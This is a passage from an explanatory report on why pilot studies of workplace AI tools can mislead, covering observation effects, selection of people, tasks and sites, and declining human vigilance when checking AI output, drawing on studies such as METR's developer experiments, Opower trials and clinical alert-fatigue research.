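| Cause | Does comparison with a control group remove it? | Usual bias in the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Only the part that is the same in both groups | Either direction |
| Guessing what the researcher wants | Rarely, because each group guesses something different | Ratings too favourable |
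| Expecting the AI to help | Only if the control group expects the same | Ratings too favourable |
| Extra support | Only if the control group gets equally useful support | Too favourable |

A control group that works harder or gets discouraged can distort the result just as much. In the earlier call-centre example, the assistant's true gain was seven chats a day. If the control group goes from 50 chats to 53, the measured gain falls to four, and if it drops to 47, the measured gain rises to ten. Promising the control group the assistant later may reduce resentment. Randomising whole offices instead of individual agents also helps, because agents are less likely to compare themselves with people in a different office.

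Data from outside a study can reveal changes that comparing its groups would miss. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, describe their own trial of posters and pamphlets promoting flu vaccination. Vaccination rose in both groups while public health data showed a decline, which made them suspect that the trial itself had changed behaviour. Researchers running an AI pilot can make the same check by comparing the control group with its own earlier results and with sites outside the study.

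### How to measure it

Very few researchers have measured these effects in real AI deployments. Almog's experiment used a real job but lasted half an hour. Almog also cites research in which judges used algorithmic recommendations differently under greater public scrutiny, but scrutiny was tied to the timing of their re-election, so either the scrutiny or the timing could be the cause. None of these studies followed staff from an observed pilot into unobserved routine use.

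The cheapest method is continuous logging. Software can record how long people look at an AI's draft before accepting it and how much of it they change. Analysts can then compare hours with and without an observer, as Rahe and colleagues did with the dispensers. Staff should know that the logs exist. Knowing this need not bias the result if the logging continues after the pilot, because it is then part of routine use.

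Researchers can separate the effect of expecting help from the effect of the help itself by giving one group the AI's suggestions and another group a sham tool, which has the same interface and description but takes its suggestions from a simple existing rule. Such comparisons are rare even in laboratories. Kosch and colleagues found 27 publications on placebo effects in human-computer interaction, and only four compared a working system with a sham. The deception is also hard to maintain. In an experiment by Kloft and colleagues, only 27 of the 64 participants fully believed in the AI. Users would soon recognize a fake chatbot, and a sham diagnostic aid could harm patients.

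The most direct method is to randomly assign both the tool and observation, which gives four groups. In the clinic example, the AI prevents two faulty letters per 100 when people are observed and adds one when they aren't, so observation changes its effect by three per 100. With equal groups, the standard error of this change is twice that of the tool's average effect, so detecting it takes four times as many people as detecting an average effect of the same size. A smaller pilot can observe only people who have the tool, on randomly chosen days. This won't measure the AI's full effect without observers, but it will show whether people check its output less when nobody is watching.

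## Are the people in a pilot like those who use the tool later?

Alibaba's pilot included only agents with less than a year in the job, so its result may not hold for the company's more experienced agents. Selection can affect the tasks and sites in a study as well as the people. It can make a pilot's result too high or too low, depending largely on why people took part.

### People, tasks and sites

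A clinician may volunteer to test an AI scribe because she likes new software, or because she is far behind with her notes. Either way, she differs from colleagues who ignored the invitation. The tasks and sites in a pilot can also differ from those where the tool is used later. A lawyer may try an assistant on routine contracts and keep the hard ones for himself, and a hospital group may start with the hospital that has the best IT department.

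Researchers often recruit whoever is available. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts about 16 studies of how access to language models changes people's performance. The studies' participants were recruited mainly through partner organisations, social media and direct approaches, and the median study had 110 participants. The experts said recruitment could limit how well the results apply elsewhere. They also worried about differences in people's skill with AI, which keep changing as the public gains experience.

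The size of the error depends on how differently the tool affects people outside the study. Suppose a share s of the eventual users would agree to join a pilot. Let W be the tool's average effect on these willing people and R its average effect on the rest. A pilot of willing people measures W, but the average for all users is s·W + (1 − s)·R. The difference is

error = (1 − s)·(W − R)

In the invented call-centre example, the gain after a year was 15% among volunteers and 12% among all staff. If volunteers were a quarter of the staff, everyone else gained 11%. Using the volunteers' gain as the estimate for all staff would then overstate it by 0.75 × (15 − 11), or 3 percentage points.

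The formula doesn't include the number of participants, so recruiting 5,000 volunteers instead of 50 leaves the error unchanged. It matters that volunteers are younger or quicker only if the tool's benefit differs with age or speed. The same formula works for tasks if s is a share of working time, and for sites if s is a share of customers or patients.

### Do early sites predict later ones?

In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962), the sociologist Everett Rogers sorted people by how soon they adopt something new. He called the first 2.5% innovators, the next 13.5% early adopters, the next 34% the early majority, the next 34% the late majority, and the last 16% laggards. Earlier adopters tend to have more education and to cope better with uncertainty. A pilot that takes the first tenth of the staff to volunteer may include nobody from the groups that will supply most of the users. However, Rogers's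 categories describe when people adopt something, not how much they gain from it.

The clearest test of whether early results carry over comes from a programme to save electricity. The US company Opower posted letters to households comparing their electricity use with their neighbours' and giving tips for reducing it. By February 2013, it had begun 111 randomised trials of these letters with 58 electricity companies, covering 8.6 million households. Allcott (2015), in *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation*, used detailed data from the first ten sites to predict the results at the next 101.

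The letters cut electricity use by about 1.7% at the first ten sites but by only 1.26% at the later ones. All of the first 11 sites saved at least 1.34%, and 67 of the next 100 saved less than that. The 46 sites that started after January 2012 averaged 1.05%. Allcott's predictions from the early sites would have overstated the first year's savings from a national programme by $560–920 million.

Exposure time can't explain the decline, because Allcott used only the first year at each site. Nor can awareness of being studied, since most households didn't know they were in a trial. The letters were much the same everywhere, and only about 0.6% of households opted out in the first year, so the decline is close to a pure measure of the population term.

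Allcott found several reasons for the decline. Electricity companies often began with the households that used the most power and so had the most to save. Each new group of customers a company added saved, on average, 0.09 percentage points less than the group before. Richer and more environmentally minded areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and people there responded to it more. Investor-owned companies, whose customers responded less, mostly joined after others had shown the letters worked or after states had tightened their conservation rules.

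Little of this was deliberate, apart from the choice of heavy users. In the early years, neither Opower nor the electricity companies knew where the letters would work best. Measured differences between the companies explained just under a third of the decline from earlier to later sites. Households everywhere may also have changed over the same years, which could explain some of the rest.

Hospitals that host clinical trials are unusual too. Allcott compared them with other US hospitals and found that they were larger, did more operations, owned more advanced equipment and had lower death rates from heart attacks and pneumonia. He also describes two large trials in the 1990s of an operation to clear a blocked neck artery. The trials accepted only experienced surgeons and hospitals with low death rates. Use of the operation nearly doubled after the trials found it effective, but death rates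 were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials.

A hospital with good IT support and spare staff might likewise get more from an AI tool than hospitals that adopt it later. It might also get less, if its specialists already catch most of what the tool would find. Allcott mentions the possibility that innovative organisations in general gain less, because they may already run other effective programmes. The Opower trials are strong evidence that even ten large, well-run experiments can mislead, but we can't tell from them whether AI pilots overstate or understate later effects.

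A study of software companies suggests that pilots with volunteers may overstate the effects of AI. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used records from 718 firms to compare those that adopted AI coding tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. Coding agents, which can carry out long tasks semi-autonomously, raised the number of lines of code by 30%. The estimate for simpler assistants was 12%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Both estimates are at the lower end of the range in earlier research, probably because they cover everyone in a firm, including people who hardly use the tools. A pilot of volunteers would leave most of those people out.

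### METR's two experiments with programmers

A pilot that just hands out a tool attracts people who want it. A randomised trial can put those same people off, because they may have to do without the tool for some or all of the time. The research organisation METR ran into this problem when it repeated an experiment on experienced programmers.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the first experiment, which ran from February to June 2025. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with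 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, and they reported their own working times.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut task time by 24%. Afterwards, they thought it had cut task time by 20%. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Economists had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38%.

The programmers and tasks in Becker and colleagues' study were unusual. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict quality standards, and the developers knew them extremely well. They also had to split up any task that would take more than two hours. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings, and they cite research in which less experienced workers gained more from AI. The slowdown they found is therefore probably too pessimistic an estimate of AI's effect on programmers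 in general, even in early 2025.

METR started the second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10 of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks in a wider range of projects, this time for $50 an hour.

| Developers | Start of study | Pay per hour | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
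|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 original | February 2025 | $150 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 returning | August 2025 | $50 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new | August 2025 | $50 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The two estimates for the original developers, a 19% slowdown and then an 18% speed-up months later, are not directly comparable. Six of the 16 developers are missing from the later figure, and the tools, the developers' experience and the pay had all changed. The intervals around both later estimates also include zero.

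The bigger problem was that developers were keeping themselves or some of their tasks out of the study. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, even though they could choose the tasks. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Another avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand.

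Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR (2026) attributed the refusals mainly to higher expectations of AI, but thought the pay cut had probably contributed.

METR concluded that the new data were unreliable and that the measured speed-up was probably a lower bound. Based on conversations with participants, it believes AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls the experiment "only very weak evidence" of how much more. The surveys and interviews are good evidence that selection lowered the estimate, but they don't measure by how much.

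### A rough correction

A made-up example shows how much the missing tasks could matter. Suppose AI saves 4% of the time on the tasks developers submit. They withhold tasks that would take up 20% of their working time without AI, and AI would save 50% on those. The saving on all tasks is

0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 50% = 13.2%

The experiment's figure of 4% is then less than a third of the true saving. The result depends on measuring the withheld share in hours rather than tasks. If developers hold back 20% of their tasks but each takes four times as long as a submitted one, the withheld tasks make up half the hours and the overall saving is 27%.

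The assumed 50% saving on the withheld tasks is the weakest part of the calculation, because developers are poor judges of how much time AI saves them. Their predictions do carry some information, though. The pseudonymous blogger TFD reanalysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) and found a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. If AI saved only 12% on the withheld tasks, the overall saving in the example would fall from 13.2% to 5.6%.

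TFD also tried correcting for both missing developers and missing tasks. The correction assumes that half the data are missing and that the missing half resembles the cases with the largest gains, which gives a speed-up of about 20%. TFD chose values that favour a large speed-up and doesn't present 20% as a best guess.

Enthusiasts inflate a pilot's result when they volunteer to get the tool, but they deflate the experiment's result when they refuse to take part because they would have to go without it. A doctor who rushes to join a scribe pilot one year may turn down a trial the next year because it would take the scribe away on random days. As AI tools become routine, such refusals will probably become a bigger problem for controlled studies.

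Task selection can also inflate results. METR (2026) studied seven members of its own technical staff who used the coding agent Claude Code, and estimated that they did their AI-assisted tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have without AI. METR called these figures a soft upper bound because the analysis included only tasks on which people had chosen to use AI. Its second experiment had the opposite problem, because it had lost many of the tasks that suited AI best.

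### What METR has published since

METR (2026) explains how the measured gain from AI depends on which tasks are used to measure it. Suppose an engineer writes four documents and four pieces of code in an eight-hour day, each taking an hour. AI then halves the time each piece of code takes. If she still divides her day equally, she now writes four documents and eight pieces of code. Her old tasks would take six hours with AI instead of eight, a productivity gain of 33%. Her new tasks would have taken 12 hours without AI, so the gain measured on those is 50%.

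Under simplifying assumptions, the gain in the value of her work lies between these figures. The range widens as AI gets better at some tasks. If a piece of code used to take five hours and now takes one, the gain is 67% using the old list and 200% using the new one. In METR's example, the gain in value is 124%.

Pilots will therefore tend to understate the tool's value if they take their tasks from last year's workload, and to overstate it if they time whatever people now do with AI. This also affects the rough correction, because some of the withheld tasks may be ones that nobody would bother to do by hand, and saving 50% of the time on those is worth less than it sounds.

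Also in May, METR (2026) published a survey of 349 technical workers. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast, while the median answers to three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and METR warns of significant selection bias. Respondents who used AI more reported larger gains, so if heavy users were more likely to reply, the figures are too high for the whole profession.

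Other work avoids recruiting volunteers. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, and estimates that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output. The estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on evidence from inside the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Both studies cover a single AI developer, so they provide little evidence about ordinary workplaces.

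METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot of a new study design. The pilot randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same AI training script run faster. Participants using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

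Participants in this design never have to work without AI, and they can't hold back a task. However, the design measures the difference between two models, not the effect of having AI. The researchers also picked the task, so the result may not hold for other work.

### What can organisations do about selection?

An organisation can start by drawing names at random from the staff list instead of asking for volunteers. *AI and the future of work*, a pilot study of workplace tasks by the UK government's AI Security Institute, had a similar aim and was designed for a representative sample of the country's workforce. Random invitation gives reluctant people a chance to take part, but they can still say no, so the organisation should record how many refuse.

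Refusals matter less if the analysis includes everyone invited. Suppose a company offers an assistant to 200 of its 400 agents, chosen at random, and half of them accept. If the invited group handles 3% more chats than the rest, the agents who accepted gained about 6%, provided the offer made no difference to those who declined. The 3% is the better guide if the assistant will remain optional. If the company plans to make it compulsory, it still needs to know how the assistant would affect the agents who declined.

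Varying the payment at random can also help. If METR had offered some developers $50 an hour and others $150, it could have checked whether better pay brought in people and tasks with larger gains. Because it changed the rate for everyone between the two experiments, the effect of pay is mixed up with the effects of everything else that changed.

*Reweighting* gives more weight to the kinds of people the pilot has too few of. For example, if an assistant saves new recruits 20% of their time and veterans 5%, the average saving in a pilot where 80% are recruits will be 17%. If recruits are only 30% of the whole staff, reweighting lowers the estimate to 9.5%. This is correct only if the veterans in the pilot benefit as much as the veterans outside it. Reweighting can't correct for people who are entirely absent, such as developers who refuse to work without AI.

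Allcott's results show how badly reweighting can fail. He had data on income, heating, house size and other characteristics for 508,000 households. The true saving at the later sites was 1.26%. Reweighting the households to resemble those sites gave a prediction of about 1.67%, almost the same as the unadjusted figure. A regression did worse, predicting about 1.92%, because more of the later households had electric heating and such households tend to save more. Adjusting for differences between electricity companies worked better, but it was unreliable with fewer than about 25 sites, and few AI pilots have close to that many.

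An analyst who doesn't know what the missing cases are like can calculate *bounds* by working out the overall effect twice, using the lowest and highest effects that seem possible for those cases. In the example with withheld tasks, suppose AI might do anything from slowing those tasks by 20% to saving 60% of the time. The overall saving is then between 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 20 = −0.8% and 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 60 = 15.2%. If the tool needs to save 8% to be worth buying, the experiment doesn't show whether it is.

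The width of this range is the missing share multiplied by the distance between the two extremes, here 0.2 × 80, or 16 points. If 5% of the work were missing, the width would be four points. If a pilot's volunteers represent a tenth of the staff, it is 72 points, which is too wide to guide a decision. Bounds are most helpful when few people or tasks are missing, and they show how much an organisation could narrow the range by persuading more people to take part. Chance variation in the measured effect adds further uncertainty.

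The best remedy for biased site selection is to choose sites at random. Allcott simulated this with the 111 Opower results and found that random choice gave much better predictions than taking sites in the order they joined. Effects at individual sites had a standard deviation of 0.45 percentage points, so the average of ten random sites would typically be off by about 0.45/√10, or 0.14 points. The average effect at the first ten sites to join was about 0.4 points higher than at the later ones. Taking sites in order of joining came close to the accuracy of random choice only after all but the last 10 to 30 had joined.

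Pilots need random assignment within sites, even when the sites themselves are chosen at random. In Allcott's data, trials at other sites predicted a site's result better than a non-randomised comparison at the site itself did. An organisation that can afford only five sites should still randomise who gets the tool at each one, perhaps with a holdout or a delayed rollout.

Sites can refuse to join a pilot, just as people can. Researchers evaluating a US job-training programme had hoped to choose sites at random, but only 16 of the 200 they approached agreed. A hospital group can require the hospitals it chooses to take part. If staff at some of them hardly use the tool, the result should still include those hospitals, because staff at similar hospitals may hardly use it after a general launch.

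## Do people check AI output less carefully as time passes?

Even a pilot that includes the right people can give misleading results if those people later change how they work. Many AI tools are safe only because somebody checks their output. A doctor reads a drafted note before signing it, and a programmer reads a command before letting a coding agent run it. *Vigilance decline* is a fall over time in how carefully people make these checks. It differs from deskilling because the person could still find an error by looking properly.

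If people check AI output less carefully after a pilot, more of the AI's errors get through, so later use is less safe than the pilot suggested. Work is probably also faster than it was in the pilot, because people spend less time checking.

### What a lower catch rate does

Suppose an AI makes errors in 20 of every 1,000 cases, and staff catch 90% of them during the pilot, so two get through. If staff catch only 60% a year later, eight get through. The catch rate has fallen by a third, but the number of uncaught errors has quadrupled because the share that staff miss has risen from 10% to 40%.

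If e is the AI's error rate and c is the share of errors people catch, then

uncaught errors = e·(1 − c)

With a catch rate of 60%, the AI's error rate would have to fall from 2% to below 0.5% (0.002/0.4) for the tool to be safer than it was in the pilot, when uncaught errors were two per 1,000.

| Share of errors caught | Caught per 1,000 cases | Uncaught per 1,000 cases | AI error rate that keeps uncaught errors at 2 per 1,000 |
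|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 18 | 2 | 2% |
| 80% | 16 | 4 | 1% |
| 60% | 12 | 8 | 0.5% |
| 30% | 6 | 14 | 0.29% |

If staff check less carefully and catch 12 errors instead of 18, they log a third fewer corrections. A manager who monitors the tool by counting corrections could easily conclude that the AI has improved. To tell whether it has, the manager needs to know how many errors there were, for example from a careful second review of a sample.

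As with the clinic's AI-drafted letters, a lower catch rate can also turn a tool that prevents errors into one that adds them.

### Why people miss errors

People miss errors for several reasons that work on different timescales, and the fastest is tiredness within a session. Norman Mackworth studied this in the 1940s, after radar operators had been missing signals late in their watches. In his clock test, people watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and pressed a key whenever it made a double jump. After about half an hour they noticed 10–15% fewer double jumps, and their performance kept falling, more slowly, for the rest of the two hours. Researchers can detect this decline on the first day of a pilot if participants work normal shifts. Studies of AI workflows usually use a single session of 30 to 60 minutes, which covers only the start of the decline.

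People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when only one in 100 did. This effect doesn't take months to develop. A pilot will show it if the AI's errors are as rare as they will be in routine use, but a test that includes extra wrong outputs to save time will make people look more careful than they are.

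The rarity of errors also reduces the benefit of a more accurate AI. If people missed errors at the same rates as Wolfe's volunteers missed tools, an AI with a 10% error rate would leave 16 uncaught errors per 1,000 cases, and one with a 1% error rate would leave three. Uncaught errors would fall only about fivefold for a tenfold drop in the AI's errors.

People who use a reliable machine for a long time can develop *complacency*, which means they monitor it less than they should. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it is wrong. Complacency appeared when people had to divide their attention among several tasks. It affected both experts and novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Automation bias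 affected teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions did not prevent it.

Automation bias can be present from the first day. Complacency takes time to develop because people must first come to see the system as reliable, so a short pilot may capture only its beginning. A pilot may miss complacency altogether if managers lighten participants' workload to make room for the study, because people then have time to check everything.

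The slowest process is often *habituation*, in which an alert loses its effect through repetition. Its speed depends on how often the alert appears. People may start ignoring a warning within a week if they see it 20 times a day, but could take years if they see it monthly.

| Cause | When it sets in | What a pilot needs in order to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Tiring within a session | Within about half an hour; rest reverses it | Shifts of normal length |
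| Rarity of errors | As soon as errors are rare | A realistic error rate and many cases |
| Automation bias | From first use | Someone who knows which advice was wrong |
| Complacency | After a long run of correct output | A normal workload and often more time than pilots have |
| Habituation to alerts | After many repeats | Enough time for each user to see many alerts |

### Do doctors stop responding to alerts?

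The longest records of how people respond to automated advice come from clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians alerts, risk scores, image markings or recommendations about a patient. When a doctor prescribes a drug, the software may warn that the patient is allergic to it. Doctors *override* an alert when they carry on without doing what it recommends. They override between 49% and 96% of drug alerts, according to an earlier review cited in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017).

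The usual explanation is "alert fatigue", a term that Ancker and colleagues point out covers two ideas. In *overload*, clinicians get too many alerts to pick out the useful ones. In *desensitisation*, the same alert becomes less effective the more often a clinician sees it. Removing useless alerts should help with overload, while changing the look of an old alert should help with desensitisation.

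The team tested both ideas using records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York between January 2010 and June 2013. The records included about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to offer a vaccine, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. Overload should make clinicians who get more alerts accept a smaller share of them, while desensitisation should make acceptance of a new alert start high and then fall.

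The evidence for overload was fairly strong. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients they saw made no difference. Drug warnings were harder to analyse because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them, which left little room for a decline.

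Overload can make a pilot's results too favourable even if people's attention doesn't fade over time. A hospital might test one AI alert and later add three more per visit. If the relationship in the New York data is causal and holds over that range, each added alert would cut acceptance by 30%, taking it from 20% to about 7% (20 × 0.7³). A longer pilot of the first alert would not detect this decline, because it comes from alerts added after the pilot.

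Ancker and colleagues found no evidence of desensitisation, but this part of their study had enough data on only six new reminders, from 46 clinicians. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for only one, a flu vaccine reminder for patients over 65, probably because more patients had already been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. For two others, acceptance rose slowly over six months and then slowly declined. The remaining three showed no clear pattern.

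The clinicians had worked with other reminders before these were introduced. Their organisation had used the same record system since 2003, and they typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year. If they had already grown used to reminders in general, they may have accepted few of the new ones from the start. The result is therefore weak evidence about a hospital whose staff have never worked with AI alerts.

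Another randomised study, by Embi and Leonard (2012) and cited by Ancker and colleagues, did find a decline. Doctors received alerts asking them to consider patients for a clinical trial, and their response rate fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks. If the decline was steady, a four-week pilot would have shown a drop of less than two percentage points, which is easy to mistake for chance. Doctors lose little by ignoring a recruitment alert, so they might keep responding for longer to a warning about a dangerous drug.

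### A slow rise in overrides

Better design may delay the decline. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) covered 2.7 million drug alerts to 993 doctors over 18 months at a hospital in Seoul that had introduced a new record system in 2016. The alerts appeared under the prescription as the doctor typed, instead of interrupting with a pop-up window, and disappeared if the doctor made the recommended change.

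Doctors overrode 61.9% of the alerts, near the low end of the range in earlier research. The override rate turned upward at month 12 and was on average 4.9% higher in the last six months than in the first 12. It rose in the outpatient, inpatient and emergency departments. The increase was larger among trainees and junior specialists than among professors, and larger among doctors who received more alerts.

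A six-month pilot of this system would have ended well before overrides increased. The study followed the same doctors throughout, so staff turnover cannot explain the increase. But there was no control group, and the number of alerts also rose after the first year, so the cause may be overload rather than a year of exposure. Changes in the alerts themselves may also explain it, since the supplier updated the drug database every month. This is moderate evidence that responses can worsen after a stable first year, but it doesn't show why.

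The changes look small but add up over longer periods. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) summarises research by Maxim Topaz and others on two large academic medical centres. Doctors there overrode 83.3% of drug-allergy alerts in 2004 and 87.6% in 2013. The share they accepted fell by about a quarter, from 16.7% to 12.4%. That is roughly half a percentage point a year, far too little for a six-month pilot to detect.

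These figures are grouped by calendar year, not by how long each doctor had been receiving alerts. Many of the doctors working in 2013 would not have been there in 2004, and newcomers might have overridden alerts more often from the start because their colleagues did. The alerts may also have become less useful as patients' recorded allergies accumulated. So although the trend is good evidence that a hospital's response to alerts can weaken over a decade, it is only weak evidence that each doctor becomes less careful.

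### Many overrides are correct

Topaz, Seger and colleagues (2015), in *High Override Rate for Opioid Drug-allergy Interaction Alerts*, analysed 342,338 opioid alerts from two Boston hospitals and found that the override rate had reached 89.7% by 2013. They also found that 38.2% of the reactions recorded as allergies did not involve the immune system, such as an upset stomach after taking the drug. Doctors often have good reasons for overriding an allergy alert, for instance that the patient has taken the drug before without trouble.

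Légat and colleagues found only one study of patient outcomes, and in it overridden allergy alerts did not often lead to harm. Much of the rise in overrides could therefore come from doctors learning which alerts are useless.

The override rate alone doesn't show whether doctors have learned to spot false alarms or become careless. Suppose 10 of every 100 alerts are correct and 90 are false alarms. At first, doctors heed all 10 correct alerts and 10 of the false ones, so they override 80%. If they later heed all 10 correct alerts but only four false ones, the override rate rises to 86% and their judgement has improved. If they instead heed six correct alerts and eight false ones, the override rate is also 86%, but they now ignore four correct ones.

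*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 drug-allergy alerts from a large US medical centre in 2023. Clinicians overrode 98.9% of them. The prescribed drug definitely matched the recorded allergen in only 9.7% of cases, so most overrides were probably reasonable.

However, these percentages mean that clinicians accepted only about 1,100 alerts, while nearly 10,000 were definite matches. Even if every alert they accepted was a definite match, they overrode more than 8,600 others. Some of those patients may have tolerated the drug before, but only a review of their records could confirm that. Cha and colleagues did not assess whether overrides were appropriate either, so their result can't show that care got worse.

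### Checking the work of newer AI

An AI tool that is usually right gives people less reason to check it. Dell'Acqua tested this in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* by hiring 181 professional recruiters for an hour to judge applicants' mathematical ability from 44 job applications, the first 12 of which were for practice. The applications came from a survey that had tested people's numeracy, so the right answers were known. Recruiters were randomly assigned to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85%, or 100% of the time. Those with an AI knew roughly how accurate it was.

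Recruiters spent about 20 seconds on each application without AI, about 30 with the 75%-accurate AI, and about 19 with the 85%-accurate AI. They followed the better AI's recommendations about 74% of the time and the weaker one's about 53%. The groups opened similar numbers of sections in each application, so they differed in effort only in the time they spent.

The effect on decision quality is less clear. Recruiters were right in 74.4% of cases with the better AI and 75.4% with the weaker one, a difference easily explained by chance. Recruiters with the weaker AI did better on a score that also accounted for their confidence, but that difference was borderline significant.

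The experiment lasted an hour, so it can't show whether checking declines over months. The weaker AI led recruiters to spend about 12 extra seconds per application in the first half of the scored task and eight in the second. Their accuracy hardly changed, so they may simply have become more efficient. The experiment is more relevant to software updates. If a supplier replaces the pilot's AI with a better one, people will probably check it less, so the benefit will be smaller than the improvement in the AI's own accuracy suggests.

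Data on coding agents cover a wider range of experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people supervise the company's agent, Claude Code. By default, the agent asked for approval before each action, but users could turn on automatic approval for all actions. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, did so in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions.

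Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

This explanation is plausible, but the interruption rate does not measure how many errors people catch. Someone who approves each step can reject a bad one without interrupting. People also interrupt for other reasons. In one sample, 32% of interruptions were to provide missing technical context or corrections, and 17% were because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

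The comparison between new and experienced users has a selection problem too. It includes only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day or more. These heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. If so, the difference between 20% and 40% overstates how much individual users changed.

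*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. Like a high override rate, this proves little, because most of the requests were probably harmless. To measure how well people spot dangerous actions, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in which it replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it.

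Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. The rarity of dangerous commands, tiredness and habituation could all have contributed to the drop. Differences between testers could also have contributed, if those who clicked through requests fastest were more likely to reach 50. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also had a stake in the result, since it was replacing manual approval with an automated check.

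The decline in the catch rate from 17% to 5% raises the share of dangerous commands that get through only from 83% to 95%. Poor checking at the start of the session was the bigger problem, and even a very short pilot could have found it. But in the example where the catch rate falls from 90% to 60%, most of the later harm comes from the decline.

There is good evidence that people adjust their checking to how many alerts they get and how reliable they think a tool is. The evidence that they become less careful over months of using modern AI is weak, because none of these studies measured how the same users' rate of catching errors changed over that time.

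### When is it sensible to check less?

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects to Dell'Acqua's interpretation on the grounds that checking a tool that is nearly always right can waste people's limited time. The better AI was right 85% of the time on its own, but recruiters using it were right only about 74% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every recommendation.

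Dell'Acqua's figures also suggest that roughly 70% of the recruiters' corrections to the better AI made the decision worse. Recruiters disagreed with that AI in about 26% of cases and ended up about 11 percentage points less accurate than it was. Each decision was a yes or no, so whenever a recruiter and the AI disagreed, exactly one of them was right. The AI was therefore right and the recruiter wrong in about 18% of all cases, and the reverse was true in about 8%.

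Collins also notes that the recruiters had read different descriptions of the two AIs. One AI was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, the other as having performed "well" and made "some". This wording, rather than the AIs' accuracy, may have affected how much effort the recruiters made.

Whether a check is worthwhile depends on what it costs and what it prevents. If a check costs k and catches a share c of errors, and an uncaught error costs L, checking pays when

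e·c·L > k

Suppose a check takes two minutes and catches 90% of errors, and an uncaught error takes five hours to fix. At an error rate of 2%, checking saves an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × 300 = 5.4 minutes per case, so it is worth doing. At 0.5%, it saves only 1.35 minutes, less than the check takes, so staff would be right to stop.

If staff stop checking when the AI's error rate falls to 0.5%, five errors per 1,000 cases get through, compared with two during the pilot. The total time spent on checking and lost to errors still falls, from 2,600 minutes per 1,000 cases to 1,500. That may be a good trade-off for a company correcting invoices, but not for a hospital if the errors injure patients. If an error does as much harm as losing 100 hours of work, the same two-minute check is worthwhile at any error rate above about 0.04%.

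Individual users may also misjudge how much checking is worthwhile. A doctor who skips a check saves her own time, while the patient bears most of the risk. She also judges the AI mainly by the errors she notices. If it is wrong in 20 cases per 1,000 and she catches 12, its error rate looks like 1.2% to her instead of 2%. The less she checks, the more reliable the AI seems, so she can end up checking too little even if she is trying to check the right amount.

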